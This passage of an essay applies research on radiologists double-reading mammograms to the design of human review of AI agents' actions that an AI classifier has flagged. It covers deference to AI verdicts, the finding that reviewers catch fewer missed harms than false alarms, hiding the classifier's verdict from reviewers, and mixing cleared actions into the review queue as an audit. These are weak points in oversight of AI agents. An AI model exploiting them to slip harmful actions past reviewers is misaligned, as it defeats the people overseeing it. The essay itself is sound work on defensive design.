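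The most experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong, though they would presumably have got many of them right without a suggestion. The experiment measured trust in a made-up system that was wrong unusually often, and a deployed tool might affect people differently. But people reviewing an AI judge that is right 99 times out of 100 would have far longer to build up trust in it than these readers, who had ten mammograms in which to do so.

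People don't always defer to machines, though. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling the second reader whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist also raised the correction rate, from 13.6% to 19.1%. The four radiologists had seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may have made them more sceptical.

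The second readers were better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed cancers, which is worrying for a last layer. Across 1,760 readings, they dismissed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms, or 49%. They found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first readers had missed, or 38%, and dismissed 13 of the 316 the first readers had found, for a net gain of seven cancers. It seems easier to reject a mark than to find something where there is no mark. A person placed after an AI judge will probably be more useful for releasing harmless actions it blocked than for catching harmful actions it let through.

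A simple precaution is to show the reviewer the action and the evidence, record a decision, and only then reveal the classifier's verdict. This doesn't remove the bias completely. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who worked in that order. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI's output highlighted something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Recording the first decision still lets a company measure how often the verdict changed reviewers' minds and whether the changes were for the better.

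### Two readers who don't confer

Breast screening also offers the best evidence on what a second reader adds, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader didn't know the first one's decision. Across 99,013 screens, the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%, and recalled 612 more women to do so. As in a veto chain, the extra check caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

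Some programmes let the second reader see the first one's decision. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* compared this with separate reading in the southern Netherlands, switching between the two methods every month over 87,487 screens. The programme caught 83% of cancers with separate reading and 76% when the second reader knew the first result. Separate reading also led to about four more recalls per thousand women. The same people read the screens under both methods, so much of the second reader's value came from not knowing the first reader's decision.

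That comparison may also explain why having two people search together didn't help with rare targets. Two reviewers are more like one check than two if they discuss a case, or if one sees that the other has approved it.

Doctors still disagree about how much the extra detection is worth. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be smaller and of lower grade, and treating some of them may not help patients. European guidelines used to recommend separate reading and now make no recommendation outside research. This doubt applies less to agents, since stopping a database deletion has no such drawback.

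Separate reading is hard to arrange when a reviewer receives only flagged actions, because an action's presence in the queue reveals the classifier's verdict even if the screen hides it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly notes that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists may shift their threshold without realising it because they know that cancers are more common in the pile. That shift might be welcome in an agent's reviewer, as it would make them readier to block actions. A designer who wants an independent opinion could mix in some actions that the classifier cleared, along with the planted ones, so that a place in the queue reveals less. The cleared actions would also serve as a random audit of the classifier.

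In the example with 10,000 actions, having a person read every action separately, as radiologists read every mammogram, would take 333 hours a day. Separate review is feasible only for a short list of actions that a fixed rule can identify in advance, such as payments above a certain size or deletions in production. With 20 of those a day, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours, and the classifier's output would not affect which actions the reviewer saw.
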